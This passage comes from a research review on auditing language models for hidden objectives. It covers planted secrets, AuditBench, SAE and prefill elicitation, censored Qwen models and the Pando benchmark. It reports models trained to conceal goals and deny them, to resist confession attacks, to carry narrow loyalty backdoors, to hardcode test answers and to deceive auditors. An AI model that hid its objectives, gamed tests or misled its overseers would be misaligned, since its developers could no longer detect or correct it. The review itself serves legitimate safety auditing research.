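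It isn't clear why the replica revealed less than the original. The two differ in their base model and training. The original researchers put a special tag in front of each fake document so that the model wouldn't reveal its goal when sampled from an empty prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues left the tag out, which should have made the replica reveal more, but the adversarial training seems to have outweighed this effect.

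### A test of the motive that needs no confession

An auditor who already suspected the motive could look for it in the model's behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested for it by giving the model several news articles, one of which reported a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. They then asked about an unrelated article and checked whether the answer followed the preference. In some versions the article attributed the preference to reward models, and in others to a different source, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician.

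A model that only imitates what it has read should treat all of these alike, while a model whose objective is high scores should give special attention to the reward model. In the original Haiku model, the gap between the two grew by 11 percentage points over training. In the Llama replica, the gap was small and the error ranges largely overlapped.

The test uses only inputs and outputs, and it gives more direct evidence of the motive than a confession does. But nobody would think to run it without already suspecting that the model cared about reward models. It could confirm that suspicion for an auditor who had got it from another source.

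### Feature 30277

When the attacks failed on the finished replica, Sheshadri and colleagues tried an SAE. Goodfire had trained it on the ordinary version of Llama 3.3 70B, so unlike the SAE in the original game, it had not been trained on the fake documents. The researchers added up each feature's activation at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, across all the prompts in their DPO dataset. They then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

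One of them, number 30277, fired when the model acted on a bias. It fired when the model put a country's population in brackets, wrote whole numbers with a decimal point, recommended films, encouraged the user to vote or turned a contrast into a compare-and-contrast list. It also fired on parts of the fake documents that mentioned the Oxford study or described the biases. The researchers concluded that the model had learned some common mechanism behind these very different biases.

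In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature fires mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, and sometimes on text about machine learning. This mixed meaning weakens the case for a common mechanism, because a feature for technical writing might well respond to decimal points and population figures anyway, although that wouldn't explain the films or the voting. It also makes the feature easy to overlook, since an auditor who looked it up would find a lot of chemistry and have little reason to choose it over the other 19.

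The researchers also knew the answer when they searched. They drew their prompts from a dataset built around the biases, and they could recognise a biased token. A search by people who know the answer should count as weaker evidence, equally so whether they search inside the model or outside it. Sheshadri and colleagues say they ran no auditing game on the replica, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team find the hidden goal.

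Evidence from the original model gives some reason for doubt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor an SAE trained only on generic text, and it did not reliably improve the auditor's results. The SAE revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them.

A follow-up post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared the replica's activations on 3,573 pairs of replies, one concealing the objective and the other confessing it. The 43 features fired more strongly on the concealing replies. The author describes the findings as correlations only, and one of the listed features misses the post's own threshold for significance. More importantly, the two replies in each pair say different things. One feature responds to phrases such as "As an AI language model, I'm designed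 to", and another to replies that open by praising the question. Anyone could see these differences by reading the replies.

### Automated investigators

For its 2025 work on auditing agents, Anthropic built an investigator from a language model. Unlike a person, it could play the auditing game many times, starting afresh each time. It could chat with the target, analyse the target's training data and use interpretability tools. It solved the game in 13% of runs, and its main weakness was sticking to an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

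If each run has a 13% chance of success, four independent runs will include at least one success about 43% of the time. So if the pool was much larger than four, either the pooling process often missed a correct answer or the runs tended to fail together. Recognising the correct answer seems to be hard for software too.

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning rather than exact wording, were both key to winning. The SAE behind this result was trained on the fake documents, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the investigators failed when they used an SAE that was not. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the investigator. It took precautions against overfitting, but warns that the results may still be unrepresentative.

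In an example that Anthropic highlights, the investigator used interpretability to guess that the target model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with it. But Anthropic also published the record of a run without interpretability tools, and the final report from that run lists the same habit. The investigator in that run could chat with the target, prefill its responses, send raw text queries and search the training data. It began by asking simple questions and listing oddities. By turn 30, nearly a hundred turns before it searched the data, it had guessed that reward-model training had given the target a commercial bias.

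The investigator had been given a large hint before it reached this apparent near-solution from prompting alone. It wrote in its first notes that developers had trained the target "against reward model". At turn 126 it searched the training data, found more than 175 matches for the habits it had seen, and came across the fake Oxford study.

The investigator then continued for another 650 turns and partly abandoned the answer. It noticed the habits in conversations about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting. Reasoning that no study of RLHF would cover such subjects, it concluded that someone had planted fabricated material across many fields of knowledge. A simpler explanation is that a model that has learned to add atomic numbers to answers about chemistry will also add them to answers about honey. The investigator did not settle on the right motive, even though it had found the document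 that explained it.

### Winning without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the game in 2026 with an investigator built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original paper. They gave the investigator different sets of tools in different runs. This design comes much closer to separating the effect of access to internals from the effect of access to data than the contest between human teams did.

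When the investigator could search only the pretraining data, which contained the fake documents, it did well without any information from inside the model. It often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the Oxford study almost at once. Adding a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in sentences, did not help. The investigator did worse when it could also search data from the later training stages. It assumed the problem was there and spent most of its time searching that data. In that case, the NLA did help.

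When investigators had no access to the training data, the results favoured looking inside the model. Anthropic reports that investigators with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while those without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the investigator got the target to show one of its habits, ran the NLA over the reply, and found that the output described the habit as a known reward-model bias.

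The definition of winning affects this comparison. To win, a report had to establish that the target *knew* its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models. The researchers also extended their grading rules to credit evidence from the target's internals, because they thought the older rules undervalued it. These rules are reasonable, but under them an investigator limited to conversation could hardly win unless the target admitted something. An investigator that correctly inferred the motive from the target's habits might still have lost.

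A sceptic could also object that an NLA's output is itself a kind of confession. The researchers trained the NLA only on generic text, but they started from a copy of the target, which had already been trained on the fake documents. The copy might be repeating what it learned from them rather than describing the activation it is given. But NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model started with the same knowledge, and they named specific habits without mentioning reward models. The difference therefore probably comes at least partly from the activations.

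### How reachable was the objective?

An investigator who didn't know the answer found many of the model's habits from outside, just by chatting with it. An investigator who could search the training data could also have found the planted study that explained those habits without looking inside the network. But searching the data is not prompting, and most outsiders would not have had the data.

The evidence is weaker for prompting alone. The original model revealed its hidden objective in about one in nine third-person samples, so 25 tries would probably have produced a revealing one. But only someone who already knew what counted as revealing could have measured that rate, so it shows only that prompting could find the objective again once it was known. No published run shows a blinded investigator reliably identifying the objective through prompts alone, and the investigators who had neither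 the training data nor an NLA almost always failed.

The replica is stronger evidence that auditors need more than prompts, since even attackers who knew its hidden objective could not get it to state it. But its developers had trained it specifically to resist such attacks, and a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be much easier to expose with prompts. Such a flaw may also be harder to find in the training data. Anthropic points out that the data responsible for a real model's misaligned motive could be extremely rare, or that no particular data might be responsible. An auditor would then have nothing like the Oxford study to search for, and the model might have no name for its motive that a prompt could elicit.

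## Which tools find secrets that researchers have planted?

Anthropic's auditing game involved a single hidden objective, so its results may depend heavily on that model's quirks. To compare tools more fairly, researchers have since planted many secrets of different kinds and given automated auditors one tool at a time. Black-box tools did best in both main comparisons, though their lead is less general than the average scores suggest.

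### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained three kinds of model, each of which uses a piece of knowledge while denying that it has it.

The secret-word model, built on Google's small Gemma 2 9B, plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag" without ever writing the word. Its training data, 300 conversations of hints, doesn't contain the word either, so the model has to infer it.

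The encoded-instruction model, built on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, receives each question with an extra instruction in Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. It follows the instruction, for example by answering in Polish or in the style of a telegram, but won't reveal the instruction's contents.

The user-gender model, another Gemma, has one version that treats every user as a woman and another that treats every user as a man. When a user asks how much iron to eat, the first recommends 18 milligrams a day and the second recommends 8. When a user asks what their gender is, both versions reply that they can't tell.

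The auditor was a smaller language model. In each trial it received one question, the audited model's answer and the output of one tool, and guessed the secret. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close the guessed instructions were to the real one, so the scores in that column are similarity ratings, not hit rates. The questions used for this table were attempts to make the audited model reveal its secret, and it usually refused.

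| What the auditor saw besides the question and answer | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words closest to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| SAE features, as descriptions | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| SAE features, as words | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Answer written with noise in the activations | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
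| Answer to a prompt full of examples of broken secrecy | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Prefill | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| User persona sampling | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Prefill and user persona sampling nearly solved two of the three settings. SAE descriptions came fairly close on gender, where random guessing scores 50.

The set-up accounts for part of the lead. For the encoded instructions, Cywiński and colleagues picked an auditor that couldn't read Base64, because otherwise the task would have been trivial. A person could decode the string in seconds with a free online tool, without a prefill or any activations. Asking about iron also easily reveals the gender. The researchers acknowledge that a person or a capable model could uncover these secrets in an ordinary conversation, which makes it hard to show that anyone needs special tools to find them.

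Success with a prefill also depended heavily on its wording. The researchers tried ten openings on the user-gender model, all variations on "your gender is", and used the best one in the main test. On validation questions, the best got the right gender 88% of the time and the worst 45%. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model has no validation questions with known answers, and so cannot tell which opening works best. The internal tools benefited from similar choices by the researchers, who picked which layer to read and, for gender, read the activations at words such as "I" and "my" in the user's question, where they expected the model to represent the user's gender.

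### Why the secret word was different

An earlier draft of the same study had a different result for the secret word. The logit lens and SAEs did best in that setting, while prefill-based methods did best in the other two, so the secret word became a natural example of a secret that people could find only by looking inside the model.

Cywiński and colleagues have since explained that their training had made the internal tools look unrealistically good. They had trained the secret-word model only on material about its secret. A model trained on such narrow data can end up with activations that lean towards the secret whatever it is doing, including when it refuses to answer. The researchers retrained the secret-word and user-gender models with ten times as much unrelated chat mixed in. No method does well on the new version. User persona sampling scores best, at 7.2%, and prefill and the logit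 lens are practically tied at a little over 4%.

The internal tools fail here because the model doesn't need to represent "gold" to refuse to say it. If the secret plays no part in the computation, the activations won't show it. The results on ordinary game prompts, such as "Give me a hint", support this explanation. The model has to use the secret word in its computation to write a hint, and with those prompts the logit lens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%. As a control, the researchers applied the same tool to the original Gemma model, which had no secret, and success fell to 19%. The useful signal therefore came from the secret-keeping model and not from the topic of the hint.

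Even so, the hints give a lot away. One described something that is both a metal and a colour, resists rust and interested alchemists. Most adults would have guessed "gold" straight away, but the auditor that managed only 42% was a model with 4 billion parameters, so the logit lens was partly making up for a weak auditor. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), an earlier study of the same guessing game, also read the activations while the model was giving hints. For a model whose word was "smile", it found an SAE feature for smiling that fired strongly across the reply, though the word never appeared there.

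Prefill failed on the secret word for a different reason. The model seldom refused to complete the sentence, but it gave the wrong word, often "secret". The researchers noticed that it occasionally gave the right word in another language. Asking for the word in one of 20 other languages and prefilling the answer raised the success rate sharply, but asking in another language without the prefill did little. The researchers think training had suppressed the English word "gold" but not its translations. Combining prefill with another language is a black-box method, and the clue that led to it came from the model's outputs. But the researchers already knew the word, so they could recognise a translation of it among many wrong answers.

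### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench is a much larger test and closer to a real audit. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from constant flattery to a slight bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described a fictional model, PRISM-4, as having the behaviour. These models then played the part of PRISM-4.

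Many of the models confessed when asked. Models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations to about 9%, according to the post by Sheshadri and colleagues that introduced AuditBench. So the researchers also trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained models to imitate innocent replies rewritten from the confessions. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) used those replies as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones, and it produced models whose secrets were harder to find. Combining fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

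The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 per target model.

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
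| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user persona sampling or prefill | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefill | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for the technique, runs the target on each one, and gives the investigator the results. The investigator can add a hint about what to look for. Petri is a separate auditing program that expands short instructions into long conversations with the target.

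Prefill and similar tools did not help the investigator when it had to operate them itself. They helped only when another model supplied a large and varied batch of inputs, so much of the most successful tools' advantage probably comes from the variety of inputs.

The five white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped only on the easiest class of models, those that had learned from documents and had supervised training not to confess. On that class they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, while scaffolded text completion reached 86.6%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same training not to confess, white-box tools made almost no difference. On the KTO models, investigators with white-box tools did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than those with chat alone.

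Simple chat was enough to find several of the behaviours, such as flattering everyone or constant self-promotion. The investigator did worse on average with Petri than with chat alone, but found different behaviours more easily. With Petri, it found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

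The original AuditBench models also had a flaw that nobody had planted. When the researchers had a language model check 11,060 transcripts for unintended behaviour, it found that some target models continued past the end of their answer and wrote an imaginary reply from the user. This happened in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all from KTO models. A bug had caused it by putting user messages among the good examples in the training data. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, which is why the current figures differ from those first published. They found the problem from the models' outputs and explained it from the training data, without needing to look inside the network.

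### A bias against regulation and a fondness for one company

One of the 14 behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one version of the model on documents and used supervised training to teach it not to confess. An investigator that could only chat with this version found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, the investigator found it in 8 of 16.

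The SAE tool gave the investigator the features that fired most strongly while the target processed 50 generic questions, after filters had removed features about grammar and positions where the features had no common theme. The list included features about AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems, so the investigator questioned the target about AI policy and found it more critical of AI regulation than of regulation in other fields.

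In this case an internal tool gave the investigator an idea that it had almost never reached by chatting with the model. As with the invented repair chatbot, the final evidence was behavioural, but the investigator looked for it because of the internal tool's output.

Other tools did better on the same model. The investigator found the answer in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, in 15 of 16 with scaffolded prefill, and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion. Chat alone missed the behaviour because the investigator rarely raised the right subject. A large batch of varied prompts fixes that just as well as a list of features does.

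No white-box tool uncovered another behaviour, in which the model praises the work of Anthropic researchers without reservation but treats everyone else normally. An investigator will see nothing odd unless it claims to work for Anthropic, and it has no obvious reason to try that. With scaffolded user persona sampling, the helper model had the target write messages as the user, and some of these imaginary users introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the version trained on conversations.

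Surprisingly, the version trained on conversations produced the lines of an Anthropic researcher when asked to play the user, even though its training scored only the assistant's side. Training the model to answer a certain kind of user apparently also changed the kind of user it predicted.

### Evidence that the investigator didn't use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an investigator, by applying it to a target and having a language model judge whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools did well in this test but did not improve the investigator's results. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

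Investigators often didn't use a good tool when they had one. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. The investigator with plain text completion succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviours that scaffolded text completion reliably exposed in document-trained models. When the investigator could prefill the target's response, it often wrote openings that the target would probably have produced anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

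Some tools also distracted investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering the models towards honesty was more distracting because it often produced false confessions, and investigators then looked for faults the models did not have.

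The remaining explanation is that recognising evidence for a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the hypothesis. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. Its SAE features included a very direct clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Black-box evidence can be misread in the same way. Petri's summaries of another target described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

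In the test without an investigator, the judge was given a description of the planted behaviour and only had to say whether an output was relevant to it. High scores on such a test show only that a reader who already knows the secret can find it in the tool's output. Studies that display a telling feature for a known secret have the same weakness. Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and a stronger investigator might have inferred more from the programming feature.

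### What narrow training leaves in the activations

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspicious training can do something more direct. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences*, compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. In its simplest form the comparison is a subtraction:

$$\delta = h_{\text{after}} - h_{\text{before}}$$

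Here $h_{\text{before}}$ and $h_{\text{after}}$ are the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, at the same point in the same text. Subtracting one from the other cancels what the two versions have in common, so the difference reflects the new training. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, a language-model agent that used these comparisons inferred the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

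This is the best result for white-box methods among the studies of planted secrets, because the same kind of agent did the task with and without them. But an auditor could know that a model's extra training was about AI regulation without knowing what the model does when someone mentions a bill. The method also needs the earlier version of the model, which a developer will have but an outside auditor may not.

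The traces may also come from unusually narrow training. Cywiński and colleagues cite this work as their reason for adding the unrelated chat, after which the logit lens became much worse at finding the secret word. The same effect may have helped the white-box tools in AuditBench. Half of the conversations used to plant a behaviour were ordinary, but all 40,000 documents were about PRISM-4 and its behaviour, and the white-box tools helped only on models trained on the documents. The regulation features also fired on questions unrelated to regulation, as one would expect if the training had biased the whole model towards its subject. Narrow training can't be the full explanation, because the tools didn't help on document-trained models that also had KTO training.

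Auditors can also compare two versions of a model from outside, by giving both the same prompts and looking for systematic differences in the answers. Such comparisons are usually called "diffing", and a 2026 paper by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues is titled *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*. The AuditBench team used that method alongside Minder's to check three of its retrained models. So the advantage over prompting that Minder and colleagues measured may come partly from having the earlier model to compare with.

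### How far does the black-box lead extend?

The 58.0% for scaffolded text completion is an average over very different models. On models trained on documents the tool reached 86.6% with supervised training against confession and 82.6% with KTO. Each class has 14 models, so its average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%:

$$\frac{86.6 + 82.6 + 2 \times 31.4}{4} = 58.0$$

The document-trained models had just been trained on 40,000 documents about themselves, so it isn't surprising that they complete a sentence about PRISM-4 with content from those documents. Real models are also trained on a lot of text about AI systems, but that text wouldn't describe a flaw that arose through reinforcement learning. On the hardest class, where models learned the behaviour from conversations and KTO training, the investigator did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone.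 No tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, so the black-box tools have no real lead there.

Secrets that nobody planted for a test are better evidence, and Chinese language models contain some. Developers train these models to avoid certain political subjects or give false answers about them, but the models sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tried to get the truth from two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and compiled more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

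Three methods worked most reliably. The first had the model continue raw text, rather than a chat, in which a censored AI answers and an "Unbiased AI" then gives a better answer. The second put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the real question. The third, which is on the border between black-box and white-box, fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty unrelated to China. The researchers also tried steering the model towards truthfulness and removing the activation direction that corresponds to refusal, but these worked less reliably. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated falsehoods.

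So black-box methods still lead outside the laboratory, at least for getting facts out of a model when the auditor knows which subject to ask about. But Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely over questions that it always refuses. They expect that removing the refusal direction, a white-box method, would easily have performed best on the questions that the model always refuses.

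They also tested ways of detecting a lie after the model has told it. Asking the censored model whether its own answer was true worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes on the activations were about as accurate and took less compute. That is a practical reason to look inside the model, though the lies could be detected without doing so.

Narrower secrets are harder to find with outside methods. In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen models of three sizes to favour a particular politician, to the point of encouraging serious harm, but only under narrow conditions. They audited the models with prefills, raw text generation and Petri. Auditors who didn't know whom the model favoured could barely tell it from a normal one. Knowing the name helped, but detection rates stayed low. Searching the training data worked better. It found poisoned examples even when they were a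 small share of the data, though false alarms increased as that share fell. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a game run by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which teams of people with only black-box access could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

Such failures show the limits of prompting, but they don't show that reading activations would have worked. A loyalty that is active only under rare conditions may leave little trace in the activations the rest of the time, for the same reason that "gold" disappears when the secret-word model refuses. The auditor would first need to trigger the condition, and might then see the loyalty in the output.

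The secret-keeping models mostly just refuse to reveal their secrets, but a more capable model could actively mislead its auditors by planting a false answer. In a stress test of auditing methods, researchers instructed models to deceive, and the deception misled both black-box and white-box tools. This counts against the hope that a model's activations will reveal the truth when its words are false, since a model working out a false story has to represent that story too.

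Prefill works because the model continues from the supplied words as if it had written them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has found that models sometimes notice that they did not write the opening of their answer. If models get better at noticing, both prefilled confessions and failed prefills will become weaker evidence. The small models in the secret-knowledge study showed little sign of noticing, so their scores of over 95% may be a poor guide to how well prefill works on a frontier model.

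### Did outside methods beat white-box methods, or only the current tools?

Defenders of interpretability can reply that these experiments show the weakness of a handful of early tools, not of looking inside models in general. The details of AuditBench give them a good case. Its SAE, logit lens and activation oracle tools examined the target model only while it processed 50 fixed questions, so the investigator could not choose the inputs. The SAE had learned its features from ordinary Llama activations and covered only one layer. The scaffolded black-box tools, by contrast, accepted hints and tried up to 100 new inputs at a time. Zhong's complaint about comparisons that restrict internal tools to a fixed set of prompts applies fully here.

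The same scaffolding could support an internal tool, with the helper model passing its 100 scenarios about politics, medicine and programming to an activation oracle as well as to a reader of transcripts. None of the 13 configurations combined the oracle with this scaffolding, but even without it the oracle came within one run of the best black-box tools on the regulation model.

But black-box tools are also at an early stage, and AuditBench's went from no benefit to a gain of more than 15 percentage points just because another model supplied the inputs. Better white-box tools will have to beat better prompting, and they need some of the same things a good prompter looks for, such as an input that makes the model use its secret. Cywiński and colleagues also note that outside auditors generally get only black-box access to models before release, so most people who do this work today can use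 only the black-box tools, which are also the ones that performed better.

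## Do internal readings help when a model's own explanations are missing or false?

The black-box tools that did best at finding planted secrets worked by getting models to reveal them in their output. Interpretability seems most useful when a model can't explain its behavior or explains it falsely. To test interpretability tools on such models, researchers have to control what the model says about itself. Otherwise, an investigator could learn something from the model's words and credit the tool with finding it.

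Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. An internal tool can seem to help even though prompting would have revealed the same information. Suppose one investigator uses an SAE to find that the invented repair chatbot responds to deadlines, and another investigator without an SAE misses it. The second investigator could have learned this by asking the chatbot why it recommended a new machine, if it would have answered that the customer was in a hurry.

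Activation-reading tools have a similar problem. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) showed that a system with no access to the target model's internals could do well on a common test of these tools. It also found that the tools' descriptions often reflected the describing model's world knowledge rather than information in the target.

### Models trained to explain themselves truly, falsely or not at all

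Pando, the benchmark with the hidden car-buying rules, controls for this by varying the explanations. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden decision trees, which check one fact after another until they reach an answer. They trained 20 models for each combination of three scenarios (buying a car, choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy), four tree sizes (using one to four of the ten facts in each input) and three kinds of explanation.

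Under one example rule in the policy scenario, the correct answer is "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after their answer. Another third learned to give the right answer followed by a reason from a decoy rule, which used entirely different facts, such as the user's trust score. The rest learned only to answer, and when asked for a reason they mostly wrote nothing or made something up.

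For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten random inputs with the model's answers and wrote its best guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then used that guess to predict the model's answers to 90 new inputs. In most versions, GPT-5.1 also received one tool's output for the same ten inputs. In the prefill version, it received the model's continuations of "yes, because" or "no, because". The table gives the percentage of new answers predicted correctly, with margins of error of about two percentage points.

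| What GPT-5.1 saw besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

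Relevance patching is a gradient method with a modified backward pass. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how internal features influence one another and the output.

When the model's explanations were missing or false, only the two gradient methods helped reliably, by about 3 to 5 points. Asking the model for its explanations matched or beat every internal method when those explanations were true.

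The prefill version did slightly worse with false explanations than with none, because GPT-5.1 partly relied on them. The false explanations still contained information, since the decoy never shared a fact with the true rule. An investigator who knew this could have crossed off every fact in the explanation, which would have left only six candidates for a four-fact rule. Outside the experiment, nobody could count on a false explanation having no facts in common with the true rule.

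### How much can an internal signal add?

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can contribute. Let $D$ be the ten inputs with their answers, $V$ the model's explanation in words, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. Write $A_0$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor that sees $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_W$ for the accuracy of the best one that also sees $W$. The gain from the tool then lies between two limits:

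$$0 \le A_W - A_0 \le \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ measures how much, on average, the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the answer for someone who already has $D$, $V$ and $X$. It is given here in nats, and the result of a fair coin toss carries about 0.693 nats.

The left-hand side holds because a predictor can always ignore the tool. For the right-hand side, suppose the predictor assigns probability $p$ to "yes". Its best strategy is to pick the likelier answer, which is right with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$. Seeing the tool's output changes $p$, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits this average to the square root of half the information.

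For a gain of 5 percentage points, the formula requires

$$I \ge 2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

This is less than 1% of the information in a coin toss, so a tool can in principle produce a gain of this size with very little new information. But a tool may also supply much more information and produce no gain. Suppose a predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.75, and the tool's output changes this to 0.9 half the time and to 0.6 otherwise. The output carries about 0.063 nats of information, but the prediction is "yes" either way, as it would have been without the tool.

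The bound is most useful when the tool adds no new information. If a tool only repeats what the answers and the explanation already show, a perfect predictor gains nothing from it. But GPT-5.1 is imperfect, and its predictions might improve if a tool only highlights something it would otherwise fail to use. A measured gain of 5 points therefore doesn't prove that the tool supplied 0.005 nats of information.

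Another of Pando's baselines suggests that GPT-5.1 did miss a lot of the information in the ten answers. Zhong and colleagues wrote a simple program that generated 200,000 decision trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten answers and predicted each new answer by majority vote among the rest. Without any internal information, it predicted 77.1% of answers correctly for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones. The second figure is almost the same as relevance patching's 78.7%. The program had a considerable advantage because it was designed for rules that were small decision trees. Still, its success shows that the ten answers contained more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so some of the apparent benefit of gradients may have come from making up for GPT-5.1's poor use of those answers.

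### Facts the model represents and facts it uses

Zhong and colleagues explain why most of the internal tools failed by distinguishing between representing the task and computing the decision. A model given a description of a used white BMW will represent its brand, colour and condition whether or not they affect the answer. A tool that detects these concepts therefore mostly gives the investigator information that was already in the input.

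They tested this on the car models by having each tool score the importance of the five facts that had only two possible values. For the logit lens, which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether that fact was in the rule explained only another 2%. For relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The descriptions of one set of SAE features mentioned the car's condition about 110 times per input when it was irrelevant and 123 times when it mattered, but never mentioned the colour.

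Gradients did better because they measure how much a change in the input would affect the decision. They were especially useful for identifying the right facts. Investigators with relevance patching scored 78.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing facts and wrongly included ones, compared with 61.6 for those with only the ten answers. Prediction improved much less, because an investigator can know that the price matters without knowing at what price the decision changes. A tree that uses four facts has 15 such conditions, and no method predicted much more than 60% of answers for trees of that size.

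Zhong and colleagues identified the relevant facts from outside the model to get the correct answers for their scoring. They changed each fact's value 10,000 times while holding the others fixed, and counted the fact as relevant if the model's output changed more than 1% of the time. This requires many queries, and gradients helped most when queries were scarce. With only three example answers, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were missing or false, and its lead shrank as the number of examples rose to 50.

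They also tried to improve the results from the other internal tools. Mixing ordinary text into the models' training, to keep their activations closer to those the SAEs had learned from, made no significant difference. An automated researcher built on Claude Code then spent about 25 hours testing 78 versions of the investigator, including some with SAE features and attention weights. The best version beat relevance patching by one or two points, and the search found no new kind of useful signal.

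Pando is a fairly easy test in one respect, because every relevant fact is clearly labelled in the input. With real models, an investigator may not know which facts to consider, and a gradient spread over thousands of words would be harder to interpret. Methods that succeed in Pando may therefore not work on real models, and failures in Pando are more worrying because they occur under these easier conditions.

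### Behaviours that nobody planted

Researchers put Pando's artificial rules into the models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied oddities that models already had. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds these oddities in answers to real users' prompts and investigates each one by editing the prompt.

It first collects 30 responses to each prompt. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads them and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. The investigator then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. The process costs about two dollars per behaviour, excluding the cost of running the model under study.

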